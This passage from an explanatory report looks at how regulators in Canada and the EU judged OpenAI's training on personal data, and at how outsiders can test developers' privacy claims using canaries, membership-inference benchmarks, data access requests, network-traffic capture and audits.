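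The court decided who could judge OpenAI, and left open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training. That question is now mainly for the Irish regulator to decide. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) said that the court had overturned the substance of the decision, but it was written the day after the ruling, before the court published its reasons. The published reasons don't support that reading.

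### Canada's ruling on filters and refusals

Canadian regulators have examined the measures themselves much more closely. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) presents the findings of the federal regulator and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four regulators investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, interviewed OpenAI's employees and tested ChatGPT. They also asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but the company refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons.

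The regulators found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information from the web and from licensed datasets. It had removed only a few kinds of website before training these models. OpenAI confirmed that it did not screen out social media or sites aimed at children, and the regulators concluded that the data necessarily included medical details, political opinions and information about children. OpenAI ran users' chats through an outside company's filter, but the filter removed only certain identifiers and could leave in someone's opinions or health problems.

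OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 refused to give out private or sensitive information 98 per cent of the time and GPT-4 100 per cent. The regulators noted that it gave these figures "without corroboration". They also found that the company's categories of private information were much narrower than the legal definition, and that it had no measure of whether the models would repeat opinions or rumours about people. Even a perfect record of refusing to give out home addresses would not show whether ChatGPT falsely accuses people of crimes such as bribery.

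OpenAI had not measured how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about individuals either. When the regulators asked, it pointed them to an outside study of how often models make things up while summarizing a document. OpenAI later published results for other models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Without web search, these models were right between 15.5 and 70 per cent of the time, averaging 41 per cent. For GPT-5 Thinking, the company reported error rates of 0.7 to 3.7 per cent on newer tests, but these tests use different questions, including requests for biographies of notable people, and don't indicate what the model would say about Dorota.

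### The evidence for OpenAI's new filter

After the regulators sent OpenAI their preliminary findings, the company told them about its new in-house filter and gave them test results that its consumer overview omits. On the PII-Masking-300k benchmark, the filter found 98 to 99 per cent of the personal information, with a false positive rate of 3 to 6 per cent. OpenAI had first fine-tuned the filter on a small part of the same benchmark, so these figures measure its performance on familiar kinds of text. OpenAI also tested the filter on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts and reported "substantial alignment" with human labels, which could mean a wide range of scores.

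The regulators treated the new filter as evidence that OpenAI could have trained the older models in a less intrusive way at a comparable cost. This is the weakest step in their reasoning, because OpenAI used a GPT-5 model to label some of the training data for the filter it released in 2026, and no such model existed when it trained GPT-3.5. OpenAI could have done better at the time, since simpler filters existed and it could have excluded more websites, but a tool from 2025 or 2026 doesn't show how much better.

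The four regulators then reached different conclusions from the same evidence.

| Regulator | Training on web data | Training on users' chats |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Breach, unresolved | Breach, with no finding on the newer measures |
| Quebec | Breach, because OpenAI could not show that people had been informed or, where necessary, had consented | Breach, because the training setting was on by default |

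The federal regulator accepted that the filter, together with refusals and other safeguards, could significantly reduce the risk. It also took into account that more people now know how AI models are trained, and that OpenAI had retired the two older models and promised to explain its practices better, including in a blog post for Canadians. It concluded that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future training. The regulators never inspected the filter, so this conclusion rests on OpenAI's own statements and tests.

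British Columbia and Alberta could not reach the same result, because their laws specify when a company may assume consent. Generally, the person must have volunteered the information for that purpose, or received notice and a chance to decline. Dorota neither gave OpenAI her number nor received notice, so OpenAI would lack her consent under these laws even with a filter that had 99.9 per cent recall.

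Quebec's regulator objected that OpenAI used chats for training by default. Since September 2023, Quebec has required technology products with privacy settings to start at the most private one, so training should have been off until users there turned it on. OpenAI argued that the rule covers only the disclosure of information to outsiders. The regulator replied that the rule also covers collection and use, and that even under OpenAI's reading, training could lead a model to reveal a chat to other users. It also found that people using ChatGPT without an account saw the notice about training only after sending their first message. In March 2026, OpenAI promised to show the notice before the first message.

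Only a negligible number of OpenAI's Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. But the regulators pointed out that until April 2024, anyone who opted out also lost their chat history, which they called a "deceptive design pattern". The low number therefore does little to support OpenAI's position, because it may reflect users' reluctance to lose their chat history as much as their indifference.

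### The proposal to change the GDPR

The EU may soon settle part of the dispute over legal basis. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, which it presents as simplifying the rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new article would expressly let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use for AI training has been legally contested.

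Critics think the change goes much further. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) says the Council's general approach makes data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that campaign groups see it as blanket permission for AI training.

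How far that is true will depend on what remains of the balancing test. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 kept the test and added safeguards, including more transparency and an unconditional right to object. The Council would also keep the present definition of personal data and, White reports, add standards for pseudonymization (replacing identifying details with codes). A developer that called its model anonymous would therefore probably still have to meet the EDPB's test.

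None of this is law yet. Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to set its position in February 2027, and Ströbele Romero found its political groups still far apart in early October. If the final law keeps the unconditional right to object, Dorota could object without explaining why her situation justifies it, though she would still have to find out that a developer might have her number.

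## How can an outsider judge a stated privacy measure?

A regulator can demand a filter's test results, but other outsiders have to start from the developer's wording. Eight questions help establish how much the developer has promised.

- Whom does it protect? A setting that keeps a user's chats out of training does little for Dorota, who has no account.
- Which data does it cover, and at what stage? A filter on training data has no effect on a page that a chatbot fetches today.
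- Does it report an effort or a result? "We take steps to remove phone numbers" describes an effort. "We removed 96 of every 100 phone numbers" describes a result, which someone could prove false.
- Against what attacker did the developer test it? A safeguard may stop a person who asks once but fail against one who asks a thousand times, fine-tunes the model or plants text for it to read.
- What are the numbers? A perfect score on 30 tests is much weaker evidence than one on 10,000.
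- Who checked? The developer may have marked its own work, paid an auditor, or released enough for strangers to repeat the test.
- What exceptions apply? Developers often put these in a different document from the promise.
- What happens if it fails? There may be another safeguard behind it, or a way for the person affected to complain.

### Three statements

OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it filtered the training data, "including to reduce personal information". It reported that Privacy Filter, its model for masking PII, had recall of 98.08 per cent on a corrected benchmark. Anthropic says in its notice on privacy requests that it uses techniques that "can reduce the likelihood" of Claude reproducing its training data.

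| Question | Astra's training data | Privacy Filter's scores | Anthropic's techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | People who appear in the training data | People who appear in any text that someone runs through the filter | People who appear in the training data |
| Which data and stage? | Training data, before training | Artificial text in a benchmark | Claude's answers; the notice does not give the stage at which the techniques act |
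| Effort or result? | Effort | Result | Effort |
| Against what attacker? | None stated | None in the headline test; the model card has separate stress tests | None stated |
| With what numbers? | None beside the clause | Precision, recall and F1 | None |
| Who checked? | Nobody named | OpenAI, which also corrected the benchmark; outsiders have tested the released model on other data | Nobody named |
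| What exceptions? | None stated | Public information; OpenAI also warns of misses on uncommon identifiers | None stated |
| What if it fails? | Not stated beside the clause | OpenAI advises human review for legal, medical and financial text | People can report an answer, but Anthropic may decline the request |

OpenAI's clause on Astra is evidence that the company runs a filter, but not that the filter works well. OpenAI's EU summary for the model helps a little with the question about data, because it lists the crawling dates as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. Dorota's 2014 concert programme falls within that period, so she can't use its date to rule out that it was crawled.

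The scores for Privacy Filter are much more informative, and anyone can repeat the test because OpenAI released the model. But the test used neither the version that OpenAI uses internally nor its real training data, so the 98 per cent score is not the share of personal information that OpenAI removed from Astra's training data. OpenAI also warns against relying on the filter to make text anonymous or to prove that a company complies with the law.

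Anthropic's "can reduce" is a weak claim, and the company gives no rates of reproduction with and without the two techniques it names elsewhere. Even the experiment that recovered most of a *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not contradict the claim, because the text might have been easier to extract from a model trained without the techniques. Anthropic's most useful answer is about what happens if the techniques fail, because it tells people what to send if Claude reveals their data.

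### Tests that could settle such claims

| Test | What it can show | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries | Whether a model learns and reveals a known kind of record | The training data before training, and the probabilities the finished model gives to text |
| Membership inference | Whether particular text was in the training data | The model's probabilities and a fair comparison group, which usually requires open training data |
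| Data access request | What a company says it stores about someone | Proof of identity and a legal right of access |
| Measurement of network traffic | What a website or app sends from the user's device, and to whom | The tester's own device |
| Audit inside the company | How a filter, an opt-out or a deletion routine works on real data | The company's cooperation, or a regulator's power to compel it |

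### Canaries

A canary is an invented record that a tester plants in the training data to find out whether the model will reveal it. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted emails from made-up people such as Noel Adler, each with its own four-digit code. After training, they gave the model an email without its code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how probable the model found them. They report the result as

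exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A code that ranks first has an exposure of 13.3, and one that ranks 5,000th, about what chance would produce, has an exposure of 1. The test can detect faint traces of a code that the model would never write out, and it puts no real person's data at risk.

The researchers, who work at OpenAI, found that the result depends heavily on how the tester designs the canaries. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small open model on canaries that each appeared between 2 and 64 times. Those that appeared twice had exposure well above chance. In a second version, every canary appeared twice, and exposure fell to the level of chance. The total number of planted records also differed between the two versions, but a developer that ran only the second would have concluded that two appearances were safe.

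Timing matters too, since a canary near the end of training can leave a stronger trace than one that appeared earlier and much more often. The text around the secret also matters. A model hardly memorized a secret code that was already in the training input, because it learned to copy the code instead. It memorized the code much better when the input left it out and the model had to learn it from the rest of the email. A developer who chose canaries that are easy to copy, perhaps without realising it, could therefore get a reassuring result. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible in the input, hidden, and replaced by another. They studied only fine-tuning of open models, so the effects may be larger or smaller when a commercial model is pretrained.

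Developers have reported such tests before. For example, Google included canaries in its evaluations of PaLM 2, a model from 2023. When a developer reports recovering no canaries, a reader should look for how often and when each one appeared in training, and what text surrounded it.

Website owners can run a simpler version. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After a model's release, the publisher ranks the real number against the alternatives. The chance that it lands in the top *k* of *N* equally likely candidates by luck is at most *k*/*N*, so a place in the top 1,000 out of a billion would happen by luck at most one time in a million. The publisher doesn't need to know anything else about the training data, because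 it chose the number at random.

Dorota's phone number could serve in a similar way if its last six digits are close to random. If the model gave her real number the highest probability of the million with the same opening digits, it would almost certainly have learned the number from somewhere, though not necessarily from the church's programme. She could run this test only on a model whose probabilities she can see. A poor ranking would prove little about the filter, because a model often fails to memorize something it has seen once, and the crawler may never have visited the page.

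It is too late to plant canaries in a model that has already been trained. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random strings that were already on the web, such as shortened web addresses and the codes that identify versions of software. A tester can generate any number of new strings by the same rules and check whether the model treats the published ones differently. In tests on open models with known training data, this method correctly identified which collections the developers had used, with no false positives. It suits code and technical forums, which contain many such strings, but a patients' forum or a church website may have none.

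### When membership inference misleads

Models tend to give a higher probability to text they trained on, so a tester can set a threshold and guess that any text above it was in the training data. To find out how often these guesses are wrong, the tester also needs text that the model did not train on. Much of the research is flawed because this comparison text was poorly chosen.

OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for Astra's training data. Astra cannot have trained on pages written after that date, so an outsider could use them as a comparison group. But those pages also mention newer events, products and people, so a test that separates them from older pages may only be detecting their age.

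In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested benchmarks for these attacks by guessing which texts were in the training data without consulting any model. One widely used benchmark takes Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as training text and pages about events after 2023 as the comparison. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the best published attack identified 43.2 per cent of the training pages, while a simple program that used only the words on each page identified 94.7 per cent. Success on such a benchmark therefore cannot show that an attack obtained any information from the model.

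Shortening the gap did not fully solve the problem. Another benchmark compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a conference with a deadline that month. Das and colleagues beat the published attacks on all eight benchmarks they examined, including one whose makers had tried to match the two groups in style. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024), a review by researchers at Imperial College London and the company Sense Street, found strong differences between the groups in all six datasets it checked.

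A sound test takes training texts and comparison texts from the same source and period, removes near-copies of training text from the comparison group, and confirms that a program without access to the model can tell the two groups apart no better than chance. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMo 2, a family of models with open training data. They always matched the groups for wording, and matched them for date and quality where they could. They discarded any comparison text that shared at least 20 per cent of its 13-word sequences with the training data. A program that used only the words in the texts then scored 0.50, which is no better than chance.

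Under these conditions, the best of 18 attacks averaged 0.68, meaning that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would pick the right one about 68 times in 100. The best of the simpler attacks scored only 0.59 on pretraining data, which Dorota's programme would most resemble. It scored 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training, which included mathematics problems that were unusually easy to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, scores moved by as much as 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 by which the best attack beat guessing.

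*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets a fair comparison more simply. It uses a copy of a model saved partway through training and compares text already used in training with text scheduled for later. Both groups come from the same collection, so neither is newer or written in a different style. This works for any open model whose developer publishes both the saved copies and the training data.

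None of this lets Dorota prove that Astra trained on her page. Zhang and colleagues point out that she would need to know how the same model would behave if OpenAI had left the page out, and nobody outside the company can train that model. Comparing the page with an unpublished draft doesn't work either, because other sites may quote a page once it is online, and the model could learn its wording from them. They do accept it as sound proof if someone can get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word.

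### What a user can check

An outsider can test a promise about deletion with a data access request. Suppose a user types an invented name into a chat, deletes the chat, waits until the stated period has passed, and asks for a copy of all their data. If the copy includes the name and no stated exception applies, the company has broken its promise. If the name is missing, that is weaker evidence that the company kept its promise, because the company decides where to search and may interpret the request narrowly. The method worked well for ChatGPT's saved memories, which OpenAI includes in the data it gives users, but people have learned almost nothing about training data from it.

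A tester can also use an invented phrase to check network traffic. The tester enters it in a prompt, records everything the browser sends, and searches the recording for the phrase, the conversation's title and the account's email address. The recording should include a later visit to the same conversation, since some chat websites share the title only then. A match is strong evidence because the tester has the actual request.

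Even a clean recording of network traffic covers only what left the device. Kochar and colleagues note that some chat services forward data to other companies from their own servers, where a browser cannot observe it. Relevant traffic may also occur on other websites, because shops that advertise in ChatGPT can install a script that reports page views and purchases to OpenAI. Observations of a cookie in the Android version of Chrome suggest that OpenAI could link this shopping activity to the accounts of signed-in ChatGPT users, though they do not show that it does. OpenAI says that advertisers do not receive conversations.

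### Tests that need the developer

For a closed commercial model, only the developer, or an auditor it admits, can:

- measure how much of the personal information in the real training data the filter finds
- plant canaries throughout pretraining
- train two versions of a model, with and without a safeguard, and compare them
- confirm that chats from users who opted out are absent from the training set
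- check that deleted chats also disappear from backups

People could measure the filter without any new training by marking 1,000 phone numbers in a random sample of pages and counting how many it masks. If it masked 962, its true recall for phone numbers on pages like these would probably be between about 95 and 97.4 per cent. They would need to measure addresses and names separately. Because this involves reading private details, it is best done inside the company, which could then publish the percentages without exposing anyone.

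An inside audit can still miss a weakness if the auditors assume too weak an attacker. The outside specialists who checked Anthropic's Clio did not consider an attacker who plants conversations in it. Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy audits are most informative when they assume a stronger attacker than currently seems practical. Readers of an audit should therefore check what the auditors could see, what they were allowed to try, and who paid them.

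### Searching a policy for contradictions

An outsider can read a privacy policy without special access, but a promise and the practice that undermines it may be many pages apart. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) automated the search for such conflicts in 123 companies' policies. Three language models split each policy into short statements and labelled each statement as a commitment or a practice. Software then paired commitments with practices and discarded pairs that were unlikely to conflict, which reduced 95,585 pairs to 293. Three models then decided by majority vote whether each remaining pair conflicted.

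They found 32 contradictions in the policies of 15 companies, or 12.2 per cent. The note-taking company Notion, for example, promised not to disclose user information to advertise other companies' products, but also said it disclosed online identifiers through advertising services. Both statements might be legally defensible, but someone who read only the promise would get the wrong impression.

The method is useful for choosing which policies to read closely, but it is not yet reliable enough to justify accusing a company. No independent experts have checked the results, so nobody knows how many of the 32 are real contradictions. The three models agreed on only 12 of them. When Brackin repeated the work seven months later with different models, the share was similar, at 13.0 per cent, but only nine of the original 15 companies were flagged again. Removing one of the filters raised the share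 to 20.3 per cent, so the first run had also missed cases. In an earlier trial, a human reviewer considered 45 of 71 flagged pairs to be genuine contradictions, while the models rejected 57 of the 71. Brackin discloses a commercial interest in software that analyses privacy policies.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 123 companies but not among the 15. Readers can infer little from this about their privacy protections, because the search excluded statements about retention, security and users' choices, which are most of what a chatbot's users want to know. It also looked for contradictions only within a single document, so it could not have found the conflict between OpenAI's two web pages on whether ChatGPT remembers health details. A company can also avoid contradictions by promising very little. The models found only three commitments in Airbnb's policy, although Brackin cautions that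 someone should check a count that low by hand.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Companies that sell AI services to businesses often point to security certificates. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls, such as its rules for who can open stored data and how quickly departing employees lose access. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include privacy. ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 27701 extends it to personal data.

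The scope varies by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which of its products are in scope for each of the three. A certificate that covers ChatGPT Business, for example, would not support a claim about a personal account unless personal accounts were also in scope.

A Type 2 report is good evidence that a company protects its chat logs from theft, because an auditor has tested its security controls. It is much weaker evidence about a model. The auditor checks that the company operates the controls it describes. If one of them is "we filter training data for personal information", the auditor can confirm that the filter ran without measuring how much it missed. A company could pass with a filter that finds only half of all phone numbers. The usual audit also doesn't try to extract memorized text from the model or test whether it refuses to give out a home address.

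A certificate also depends on the honesty of the people who produced it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates this paperwork, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve disputes the allegations and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, says its reports look alike because they use standard industry templates. A business customer can usually ask for the full SOC 2 report and check the auditor's name, the period, the products covered and any failures the auditor recorded. Dorota isn't a customer, so she would probably see only the badge on the company's website.
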